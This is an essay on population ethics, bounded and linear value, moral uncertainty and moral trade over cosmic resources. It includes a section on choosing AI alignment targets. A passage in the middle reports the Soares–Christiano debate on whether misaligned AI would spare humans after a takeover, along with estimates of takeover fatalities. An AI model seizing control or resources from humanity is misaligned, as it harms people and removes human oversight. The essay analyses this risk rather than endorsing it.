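In the table, separate aggregation gives low but positive scores if disvalue also has a floor. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any such floor implausible, because extra suffering hardly counts near it. If humanity had already created a galaxy's worth of misery, someone whose values have a floor would accept 19 billion more galaxies of misery in exchange for one happy star system. The star system would add 0.5, and the extra misery would subtract less than one part in 10 billion.

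MacAskill and Assadi test the same idea with a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly or make this future ten times larger. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness instead follows the curve *b*/(*b* + 1), a chance above 45% would be enough. Most people's judgments about suffering are probably closer to the 90% answer.

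If value has a ceiling but no floor, the best possible future is worth at most 1, while a universe full of suffering could be worth −2 × 10²¹. Humanity's survival then has negative expected value if there is more than about one chance in 2 × 10²¹ that everything within reach will end up that way, through cruelty, neglect or a threat carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this worry mainly about joint aggregation, but it applies equally to separate aggregation without a floor. It doesn't apply to Tom if he weighs good and bad equally, because the best and worst futures then have equal and opposite value for him.

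Favouring extinction in this sense means hoping for it, which isn't the same as being allowed to cause it. The result could also change if aliens would settle the galaxies in our place and were more likely than we are to fill them with suffering. Still, someone who adopted a ceiling because common-sense utopia seemed so good will dislike her view's implication that it would be better if humanity died out before reaching it.

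### The case for an easygoing view

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. If it is right, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many seemingly wonderful futures. MacAskill and Assadi say that, by their common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Ruth could reasonably be more confident of that judgment than of any formula for combining happiness and misery across star systems.

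Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that our intuition that common-sense utopia is close to the best future is misleading, because people adapt to what they have. Someone who reached this utopia would get used to it, notice how much better things could be and conclude that it was never close to the best. But adaptation might also lead them to undervalue utopia, just as people who have always been healthy often take their health for granted. So the change in verdict wouldn't show which verdict is right.

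They also argue by elimination, showing that easygoing views have unattractive consequences and concluding that only "a narrow slice" of plausible views is easygoing. But linear views have unattractive consequences too, including the fanatical gambles that ceilings were meant to avoid. A small number of formulas can still deserve a large share of someone's confidence, so how serious each view's problems are matters more than how many kinds of view have problems.

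Other formulas avoid some of the problems. One variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a factor that levels off as the population grows. In the units used here, the score is (*g* − *b*)/(*g* + *b* + 1). A flourishing solar system scores 0.5, as before. A universe with one bad life in a billion scores almost 1, so tiny flaws are not disastrous. The two million galaxies that cancel out still score almost 0 when one happy star system is added, and the universe that is 60% good scores only 0.2. This view still has a floor, and its ceiling still applies only to the difference humanity makes, so some of the objections remain. But it is easygoing without scale-tipping, so the elimination is less complete than it looked.

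Others might refuse to put numbers on futures at all. Suppose someone prefers common-sense utopia to a gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best feasible future, prefers the gamble if the chance is above 95%, and finds the two impossible to compare in between. Common-sense utopia then has no single score, and she cannot say whether it is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside and call the assumption that any two prospects are comparable "very substantive". In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that views the series argues against may be less tenable than they first appear, but are "not totally doomed".

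He also warns that a low score doesn't mean life in that future would be bleak. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of human history so far. A participant in the thread raises a more practical objection, asking why we shouldn't try to improve society step by step if we will probably miss a narrow target anyway. He cites Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* on the problem that the nearest improvement can take society further from the ideal. Moorhouse hopes that aiming for the ideal and improving step by step will mostly lead to the same recommendations, since extreme concentrations of power look bad under both approaches.

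Ruth has to accept much more than Tom does for the argument for fussiness to work. Tom need only accept that people who aren't aiming for the best will use resources less than half as well as they could, which the examples about population and digital minds make very plausible. Ruth must either accept that the ceiling applies to a universe she is almost certain is crowded, or add good and bad separately and expect humanity to spread widely with at least a little suffering. If she rejects both options, common-sense utopia keeps its score of 95%.

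### Whether futures are either excellent or nearly worthless

Even if few futures are mostly great, the others may still differ in value. If they were all worth about the same as extinction, only the chance of reaching an excellent future would matter. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb in this spirit, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule depends on futures being dichotomous, meaning that they cluster near zero or near some very high value, with little in between, whatever we do.

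They illustrate the danger with a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but also lock in authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. The total change in expected value is

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) × *K*₁ + *P*₂ × (*K*₂ − *K*₁) = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

where 1 marks the world without the government and 2 the world with it. The first term is the gain from safety and the second is the loss from a worse future. Maxipok counts only the gain, so it recommends the world government even though the expected value falls by 4 points.

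One reason to expect two clusters is that any civilisation above some moral threshold might keep improving until it was close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because they could change his mind. A low ceiling on value could also produce two clusters, with extinction at 0 and nearly every surviving civilisation close to 1. But if suffering can make a future worse without limit, surviving civilisations could also be anywhere below 0.

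The best argument for dichotomy seems to come from extremely fat tails, since a civilisation would make either the most valuable thing or almost nothing of value. The authors answer that different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that make the most valuable thing own 30% of the galaxies, the future scores about 30% on a linear view, and any other percentage is possible too. This answer is weaker if thousands of independent groups divide the galaxies, because their successes and failures would average out and most surviving futures would have similar totals. Even then, anything that changed the typical group's values beforehand would change the total.

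A view can therefore be fussy without making futures dichotomous. In the five-factor model, only 0.6% of futures are mostly great, but about a quarter score between 5% and 50%, so a future can improve a lot without becoming the best one. Suppose an agreement on space settlement would raise the share of galaxies that people use in the best way from 1% to 2%, and that the rest are worth nothing either way. For Tom, this would double the value of the future, though it would still be far from mostly great.

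## Choosing an alignment target when the right values are uncertain

An alignment target is the goal that developers try to give an AI. If an AI ever becomes powerful enough to decide what happens to other galaxies, its developers will probably have to choose that goal before anybody knows whether Ruth or Tom is right. Consider these possible targets:

- Secure share: the AI leaves humanity one galaxy, protects it, and uses everything else for purposes of its own.
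- Common-sense utopia: the AI creates this society around the Sun and leaves the rest of the cosmos empty.
- Extrapolated values: the AI uses everything within reach as people would want on reflection, along the lines of CEV.

The table scores each target on Tom's linear view and on Ruth's curve, *r*/(*r* + 0.05), assuming that the AI achieves it.

| Target | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Secure share (one galaxy of 20 billion) | 5 in 100 billion | almost 100% |
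| Common-sense utopia | 5 in 10²² | 95% |
| Extrapolated values | up to 100% | almost 100% |

An AI that leaves humanity only one galaxy therefore loses almost all the possible value by Tom's standards, but almost none by Ruth's. Even the most ambitious alignment target fully satisfies Tom only if reflection leads people to build what he would build.

The targets that suit Ruth are also easier to specify. Leaving people a secure share requires specifying what a person is, what counts as harming or robbing one, and where the share ends, but not the best use of a galaxy. Mistakes about quantity also barely affect Ruth's score. If the AI misread its instructions and left humanity a millionth of a galaxy instead of a whole one, people would still have 100,000 star systems and her score would still round to 100%. For Tom, the same mistake would make the share a million times less valuable.

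But a secure share gives people resources without ensuring that they live well, so Ruth has to trust them to turn at least one of 100 billion star systems into something like common-sense utopia. She may also care what the AI does elsewhere. If she counts bad things separately and subtracts them from the good, a few star systems full of suffering in a distant galaxy could cancel most of the value at home. In that case, the target also needs a rule against creating suffering anywhere.

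### How much security matters

Suppose developers have a 90% chance of achieving a secure share, and failure means extinction. Ruth would prefer to aim for extrapolated values only if that target had at least a 90% chance of success, while Tom would prefer it even if the chance were one in 20 billion.

Tom wants security too, since he loses everything if humanity dies out. But a large enough prize can make a risk worthwhile for him, and no prize can do that for Ruth, who has almost nothing left to gain once humanity holds a galaxy. She should therefore judge a target almost entirely by how likely it is to fail, and only slightly by how much humanity would gain if it succeeded.

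The share also has to last. For humanity to have a 95% chance of keeping it for a billion years, the risk of losing it must average no more than about one in 20 billion per year. This gives Ruth a reason to want a few more star systems than she needs, as insurance. If each system had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed by accident, having three would cut the chance of losing them all to one in a thousand, but spare systems would not protect against an AI that could seize all of them at once.

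### Whether an unaligned AI would spare a small share

People might also get a small share from an unaligned AI if it happened to care about them slightly. The alignment researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have argued about how likely this is, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints much of their exchange.

Soares argues that an AI won't have cosmopolitan values unless someone manages to build them in. He would be glad to see the universe full of strange minds enjoying strange things, but he points out that this gladness is itself a human value. An AI could be far more intelligent than any person and still turn the galaxies into something that nobody enjoys. He still doesn't conclude that humanity should do without superintelligence forever, because he thinks people relying on their own brains would also miss most of what the future could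 offer.

Christiano accepts that this is a reason not to hand the universe to an AI, but denies that it shows the AI would kill everyone. He defines "kindness" as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help whatever weaker agents happen to exist get what they want. He thinks humanity's kindness is well over a millionth, and he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI's would be below a trillionth.

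A trillionth of everything reachable is still two billion star systems. That is enough to give Ruth a score of almost 100%, but it gives Tom a score of one in a trillion.

For people living on Earth, though, timing may matter more than quantity. Ord's figure is that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the resources. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for people's sake would therefore accept a delay of less than two days, while one willing to give up a billionth would accept five years. If the fastest way to expand made Earth uninhabitable for a while, the AI willing to give up only a trillionth might not wait. Similarly, Christiano thinks that at a billionth people wouldn't have to die at all, but that at a trillionth the AI might only store their minds and run them again later.

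Christiano starts from humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, who do show some kindness to weaker creatures. He argues that if an AI's preferences are a mix of many parts, there is a fair chance at least one favours people, and such a small concern would hinder the AI too little for training to remove it. Developers also train AIs to imitate humans and to appear kind. He finds one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution shaped people's kindness while they were not very clever, whereas training continues to shape an AI after it is clever enough to notice when kindness doesn't benefit it. He replies that this matters only if kindness is a real disadvantage during training.

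Soares agrees that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would find that way. It might grant every wish, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understand friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to turn people into something else. Christiano answers that if ordinary people tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated their help, they would try something different.

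"Slight concern" can also mean two things that lead to opposite results. Suppose an AI values each star system it uses for its own project at 1, and has *R* of them. If its concern for people is satiable like Ruth's values, and fully satisfying it is worth a trillionth of the whole project, then giving people *x* star systems produces a total value of

(*R* − *x*) + 2 billion × *x*/(*x* + 0.05)

This is highest when *x* is about 10,000, so people get 10,000 star systems. But if the AI's concern is linear, and it values each star system of happy people a trillionth as much as one of its own, it does best by giving them nothing. Ruth should hope for an AI whose kindness resembles her own values and is directed at the people who already exist.

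Later contributions have not settled the matter. One answer to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* predicts that an AI built from a language model will start out about as kind as humans, who at least create nature reserves, but notes that further training could make it more or less kind. Another answer predicts that AIs will spend most of their resources competing with each other. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back.

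All of these are guesses about systems that don't exist yet, and even the more hopeful ones should not reassure Ruth. Christiano himself puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He also leaves out the possibility of spite, and an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to cruelty could do enormous harm. The dispute matters little to Tom, because he loses nearly everything whether or not the AI spares people.

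### Whether the galaxies are humanity's to lose

So far, each target's score has depended on how much of the cosmos goes to good use. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks discussions of AI risk rely too heavily on this way of judging the future. "Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that if humans only wanted to fill the galaxies with something better than paperclips, they would share Clippy's basic attitude and differ only in their favourite material. A strict utilitarian with enough power would also have a reason to kill everyone, since the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure if rearranged.

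Carlsmith distinguishes two fears that people often conflate. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will decide what happens to the galaxies and use them for something worthless. He thinks the two fears call for very different responses, and illustrates this with a thought experiment that he stresses is not a prediction.

A group of humans, in a society much like ours, love making paperclips. They keep the law, treat everyone well and make their neighbours richer. Because they are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, they gradually come to own most of the world, and later most of the cosmos, without cheating anyone. Everybody else keeps a secure "backyard" that is very large by today's standards, but the group turns most of the galaxies into paperclips.

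Ruth would have little objection to this result. Carlsmith calls it a catastrophic waste, so he doesn't share her view that the galaxies hardly matter. But he compares the dispute to a race between two countries to settle empty land, rather than to a war against an invader. He says that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, and that preferring a different use for them doesn't justify the violence people may use to defend their lives. Someone could therefore agree with Tom about what is valuable and still think it wrong to attack the paperclip lovers.

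A secure share is therefore more than compensation for losing, because it protects the lives, freedom and property that even people with very different values can agree to respect. Carlsmith adds that such respect has limits, since nobody may torture others, even on their own property. Such respect also doesn't guarantee a good future, because a world could obey all the rules about property and consent while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared.

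The thought experiment is less useful for deciding what kind of AI to build. The paperclip lovers already exist and have rights, but an AI that nobody has built has no claim that its developers could violate, so they can give it Tom's values rather than Clippy's without taking anything from anyone. The argument becomes much stronger once there are AIs whose interests matter morally. Carlsmith suggests that if such AIs exist when people choose whose wishes to extrapolate, the AIs should plausibly also have a say, and that excluding them just because they aren't human would be a prejudice. Ruth would lose almost nothing by their inclusion as long as her share stayed secure, but Tom might lose most of the galaxies if the AIs were numerous and wanted to use them differently.

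### Averaging across moral views

Developers who don't know which view is right need some way to weigh the possibilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with three versions of utilitarianism. On the unbounded view, good and bad can both grow without limit. The second view puts limits on both. The third has a ceiling for good but no floor for bad, so enormous suffering can be enormously bad. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, their illustrative values are:

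| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat a near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst, and have equal confidence in each view, the options score as follows.

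| Option | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −333 |

The safety-focused option wins by a huge margin. (Common-sense utopia for certain also averages 0.53 across the views; Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, but their own figures come to 53%.)

Nearly all of the −333 comes from the view without a floor, on which a 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 points. If we dropped that view and split our confidence evenly between the other two, the upside-focused option would win, 0.6 to 0.41. But giving the view without a floor 0.02% of our confidence, and splitting the rest evenly, would reverse the result. With equal confidence in all three views, the upside-focused option wins only if its chance of dystopia is below about one in 20,000 (with the probability taken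 from dystopia added to extinction).

The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying all the numbers in a column by ten doesn't change which gambles are better on that view, but it gives the view ten times as much influence on the average. Putting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view means assuming that the difference between them is equally important on all three.

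We could instead scale the views so that the distance between a different pair of futures is the same on each. If the distance from the worst future to the best is 1 on every view, the upside-focused option wins narrowly, by 0.17 to 0.14. It also wins if the distance from the worst future to extinction is 1, by 0.37 to 0.27. On both scales, the view without a floor can no longer overwhelm the others, because we have shrunk its enormous negative numbers.

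### Why a larger universe should not change the weights

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three of these scales because each relies on the best or worst feasible future, whose value depends on the size of the universe. Estimates of the size of the affectable universe grew more than a billionfold around the 1920s. Someone using such a scale would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects she already knew, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

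A choice involving only our own galaxy illustrates the problem. Suppose someone divides her confidence equally between Tom's view and Ruth's, and at first thinks we can reach nothing beyond the Milky Way. She can choose either one flourishing star system for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of filling the Milky Way and a 10% chance of extinction.

| What she thinks is within reach | One star system for certain | Gamble on the Milky Way |
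|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way only | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 20 billion galaxies | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Before the discovery, she takes the gamble because the Milky Way is worth almost 1 on both views. Afterwards, the Milky Way is worth almost nothing on Tom's view compared with the best feasible future, so only Ruth's view affects her choice, and she takes the single star system. Yet neither option involves any other galaxy, and she is no less confident in Tom's view. Learning that more is at stake on a view should not make that view irrelevant to smaller decisions.

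### Variance normalisation

Variance normalisation compares views by how much value typically varies on each, rather than by the extremes. We take a fixed list of possible futures and assign a probability to each. We then divide each view's values by their standard deviation across the list, which measures how far they tend to be from their average. The main argument for this method is that things in general then matter equally on every view.

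Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's own probability assumptions, the safety-focused option comes out slightly ahead of the upside-focused one. But the result can be very sensitive to those assumptions. If the list has only the four futures from the table, with probabilities of 10% for the best, 50% for common-sense utopia, 1% for the worst and 39% for extinction, the upside-focused option wins by 0.75 to 0.64. If the probability of the worst future falls to 0.1% and that of extinction rises to 39.9%, the safety-focused option wins by 0.67 to 0.09.

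The options are the same in both cases, including the 10% chance of dystopia, but the scale for the view without a floor changes. When the worst future is rarer, value usually varies less on that view, so its standard deviation falls from 995 to 316, and its score for the upside-focused option falls from −1 to −3.2. Someone using this method therefore has to estimate how likely terrible futures are in general, as well as how likely each option is to produce one.

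The list of probabilities also has to stay fixed when astronomers make discoveries. If we updated it every time the known universe grew, the standard deviation on the unbounded view would grow too, and that view would lose weight in small decisions just as before. It isn't obvious which list we should keep, since any list reflects what people believed at some point about how large and how good the future could be.

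### Pairwise comparison

Another method is to look for something on which two views clearly agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill start with the unbounded view and one with a ceiling on good but no floor on bad. On both views, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, and the views never disagree about choices that involve only bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by imagining a lower and lower ceiling on good, which in the limit gives strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. A strict negative utilitarian and an ordinary utilitarian plausibly agree about how bad suffering is, though they disagree about whether happiness can make up for it.

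If the worst future is equally bad on both views, it should have the same value on each, so we multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. That makes the best future worth 10,000 on that view, common-sense utopia 1 and the worst future −10,000.

Next, we compare the two views that have a ceiling. Any reason for putting the ceiling at a certain height presumably applies to both, so the difference in value between extinction and the best future should be the same on both. That difference is already 1 on each view, so their numbers stay the same. We can then indirectly compare the unbounded view with the view that has both a ceiling and a floor.

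The upside-focused option now averages about 1,667 and the safety-focused one about 167. Common-sense utopia is worth roughly the same on all three views, at 1, 0.8 and 0.8, but the views differ on how much better a vast good future would be. On the unbounded view it is 10,000 times better, and that difference decides the result. Pairwise comparison avoids the astronomy problem because discovering more galaxies would raise the value of the best future on the unbounded view without reducing that view's weight in decisions about one star system.

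The table collects the results. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, and extinction is 0 throughout.

| What the views have in common | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation, worst future at 1% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
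| Standard deviation, worst future at 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider variance normalisation and pairwise comparison the most plausible of these methods. With both methods, they find that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is greater for the unbounded view than for the others. They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones, at least when every option is better than extinction. If so, someone torn between Ruth's values and Tom's should often choose as Tom would.

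Ruth can fairly object that this lets an improbable view determine the choice. With pairwise comparison, the upside-focused option wins if we give the unbounded view more than about 8% of our confidence and split the rest evenly. Someone who is 90% sure that value has a ceiling would still have to accept a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Many people accept a ceiling precisely to avoid gambles like that, but the method makes them accept the gambles anyway because they are uncertain about ethics. She could also question the comparisons the method relies on. Two people can agree on every choice between bad things and still disagree about how much suffering matters, because their choices reveal only how bad each thing is relative to the others.

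### Keeping the larger future open

The example makes safety look worse than it may be, because it treats common-sense utopia as permanent. A society around one star could use other galaxies later and would lose very little by waiting. Suppose half of the common-sense utopias in the safety-focused option eventually grew into near-best futures, without any added risk of extinction or dystopia. The safety-focused option would then have a 50% chance of a near-best future and a 45% chance of remaining a common-sense utopia. The two options would be almost level under pairwise comparison, the method that favoured the upside-focused option most strongly, and the safety-focused option would win clearly under every other method in the table.

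If developers can't tell whether Ruth or Tom is right, whether a safe future can still expand later may therefore matter more than how they weigh the two views. An AI that secured the solar system and left the other galaxies unclaimed would give Ruth 95% of what she wants, and would leave Tom a good chance of getting the rest of what he wants if people later chose to build what he values. If the AI instead used those galaxies for its own project, Ruth would be just as satisfied, but Tom would permanently lose almost everything he wants.

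## Dividing resources between satiable and scope-sensitive values

Ruth needs very little of the cosmos and Tom wants nearly all of it, so an agreement could in principle give each of them almost everything they want. This would be moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

### How moral trade works

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants animals to suffer less, while her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change for the other's cause alone. Through the trade, Paul gets several hundred more dollars a year to people in poverty in exchange for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her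 effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

People with opposite views on an issue can also trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then see the two political donations together as worth $500 to their own side. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

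A trade can happen only if both parties prefer it to the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they make no deal. Sometimes no simple option meets this condition. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by joining forces, although each would rather work alone than help with the other's project. They could still toss a coin to decide which project they both work on, or one could help the other in return for a donation to a charity the helper chooses.

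Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Inspections and deposits that a cheat would forfeit can help with the first problem, but nobody can inspect what would have happened without the deal. This would be a serious difficulty in a trade over galaxies, because Ruth has no use for most of hers. Tom may suspect she would let him have them for nothing, and she has a reason to pretend she wouldn't.

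Moral trades happen, but rarely. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* describes a 1987 deal in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to deals in which political opponents give to a neutral cause instead of their own, even when the issue was abortion. People with stronger views were less willing. The most common practical worry was that the other side would be dishonest, followed by discomfort with trading on one's beliefs. The deals in the surveys involved ordinary donations, so they are weak evidence about whether people would trade away galaxies.

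### Earth for one side, the galaxies for the other

Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise applies moral trade to the cosmos. Suppose most people have common-sense values and a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while the minority fills every other reachable galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. Ruth would consider the result almost perfect, and Tom would lose only one part in 20 billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could lead to this division even if one group were much smaller than the other.

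In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a similar split between humans and digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. If the digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%, a total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it over 90% as good as having everything themselves. On Ruth's curve, that figure would be almost 100%, since 0.01% of everything reachable is two million galaxies.

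Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be hard to maintain, because digital minds could come to vastly outnumber people. One of their suggestions is to design most digital minds to want to preserve it. They acknowledge that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong. But they point out that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

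### A bargain over near and far

In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo explains why bargainers might settle on this kind of division. Nardo distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends with friends, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern resources near Earth and in the near future, while resources in distant galaxies and the far future can serve exotic values.

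In Nardo's example, each side values its preferred kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and *y* its share of distant resources. The two sides then value a division at

mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

exotic: *x* + 100*y*

If they fail to agree, each gets half of each kind, which they value at 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. The Nash solution therefore maximises the product of their gains over 50.5.

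| Division | Mundane side | Exotic side | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind to each side | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 |
| All nearby resources to mundane, all distant to exotic | 100 | 100 | 2,450 |
| The same, but mundane keeps 1% of distant resources | 100.01 | 99 | 2,401 |
| The same, but exotic gets 1% of nearby resources | 99 | 100.01 | 2,401 |
| All nearby resources to exotic, all distant to mundane | 1 | 1 | both sides lose |

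The complete split wins because each side gains 49.5, and any further transfer takes 100 times as much from one side as it gives the other. For instance, moving 1% of the distant resources back to the mundane side adds 0.01 to that side's gain and takes 1 from the other's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, produces the same split, with each side getting 99% of its largest gain.

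The Nash solution is still the complete split when the sides start out unequal, as long as the exotic side starts with between about 2% and 98% of both kinds of resources. Below 2%, the mundane side gains too little from the last of the nearby resources to give up all its distant ones. If the exotic side starts with 1%, it ends up with about 51% of the distant resources and no nearby ones, which still raises its value from about 1 to 51.

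But neither side in this example is satiable. The mundane side would be twice as happy with twice as many nearby resources, and both sides gain only because they disagree about which resources are better. The bargain is different if one side has all the resources it wants.

### Paying someone who already has enough

Suppose Ruth and Tom each own half of everything reachable, and both care only about how many star systems they have. Tom has 50% of his maximum value, so a deal can at most double it. Ruth is already within one part in 10²² of her maximum. She could give Tom nearly all her galaxies and lose only a tiny amount of value, but Tom could compensate her only by giving star systems back. As long as star systems are all they can exchange, no trade would benefit them both.

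Tom therefore has to offer Ruth something she can't get with her own galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several differences that could make such trades possible. Some groups may want rocky planets at the right temperature for life, or particularly beautiful regions of space. Others may prefer resources in our own solar system, or want them soon enough to benefit people alive today.

The simplest way to divide resources is by location. Suppose Ruth cares only about the solar system and owns half of it. On the curve *r*/(*r* + 0.05), half of it scores 91% and all of it scores 95%. If Tom gives her his half in return for her share of everything else, she gains four percentage points and he doubles his value. They can also divide resources by time. On Ord's figures, Tom would lose only one part in 50 million if he delayed his expansion for a century while Ruth's people had first use of the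 solar system's industry.

Tom can also offer security. Ruth can use her own galaxies to build defences, but she can't use them to stop Tom from running dangerous experiments nearby. Suppose that his promise not to run them lowers Ruth's risk of losing everything by one percentage point. If she keeps *K* star systems and sells the rest, her gain is about 0.01 − 0.05/*K*, while Tom's is 0.5 − *K*/*R*, where *R* is the total of 2 × 10²¹. The product of the gains is greatest at

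*K* ≈ √(0.05 × 0.5 × *R* / 0.01) ≈ 70 billion

The Nash solution therefore leaves Ruth with about 70% of the Milky Way's star systems and gives Tom everything else. She needs only about five star systems to reach 99%, but the bargain leaves her 70 billion because Tom loses so little by giving them up. If his promise were worth only a hundredth as much to her, she would keep ten times as many star systems.

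Tom gains the most if he starts with little. If he started with 1% of everything and offered the same promise, he would leave Ruth the whole Milky Way, about 100 billion star systems, and multiply his own value almost a hundredfold. This assumes that nobody else wants Ruth's galaxies. If ten people with different linear wishes each started with 1% and divided the galaxies equally, each could gain at most tenfold.

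### Three ways to draw the line

Several writers have proposed versions of this division, but they promise different things to each side.

| Proposal | Satiable values get | Scope-sensitive values get |
|---|---|---|
| Magnanimity | Enough to satisfy each value that few people oppose | Whatever their supporters have the power to obtain |
| Earth–cosmos binary | Earth and its surroundings, in roughly their present form | Everything else, to improve as much as possible |
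| Stratified utopia | The layers nearest Earth | The outer layers, with the strangest values furthest out |

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue for "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. In a world that superintelligent AI has made extremely rich, a state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its income. It would then matter enormously that the state gives 0.1% rather than nothing, but much less whether it gives 1% or 10%. We should therefore worry less about raising the average level of generosity than about making sure it doesn't fall to zero.

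This policy would use very little of the cosmos. A million different satiable values could have a galaxy each and take up only a 20,000th of what is reachable. Bostrom and colleagues support it partly as a hedge against moral error, since powerful people who give some credence to a satiable value can honour it with a tiny share of their resources. But the policy covers only values to which people have little objection apart from the resources they would use. It also guarantees Tom only a small share, so he could lose almost everything even in a perfectly magnanimous future, if its rulers filled the other galaxies with shrines.

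In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and some region around it for humans and other life, and rearranging everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open what counts as moral value, how people should live on Earth and where the boundary should be. It could enclose the solar system or the whole Milky Way. According to Baum and Owe, Bostrom proposed the Milky Way version in 2014, with the other galaxies devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible.

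Both sides give something up under this plan. Tom must leave Earth alone, which is almost no loss to him, and life from Earth can't spread beyond the boundary in its present form. Ruth might mind this if she values exploration, though Baum and Owe note that humanity has sent only five probes towards interstellar space so far. The plan also limits the damage from mistakes. If an AI meant to maximise happiness filled the galaxies with smiley faces instead, Earth would still be worth something, as long as the boundary held.

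Baum and Owe suggest several variants. People who disagree about moral value could divide the cosmos into slices and use each one differently. If there is life on other planets, they could protect those planets too. If better ideas emerge during the expansion, people could leave the older regions as they are and apply the new ideas further out.

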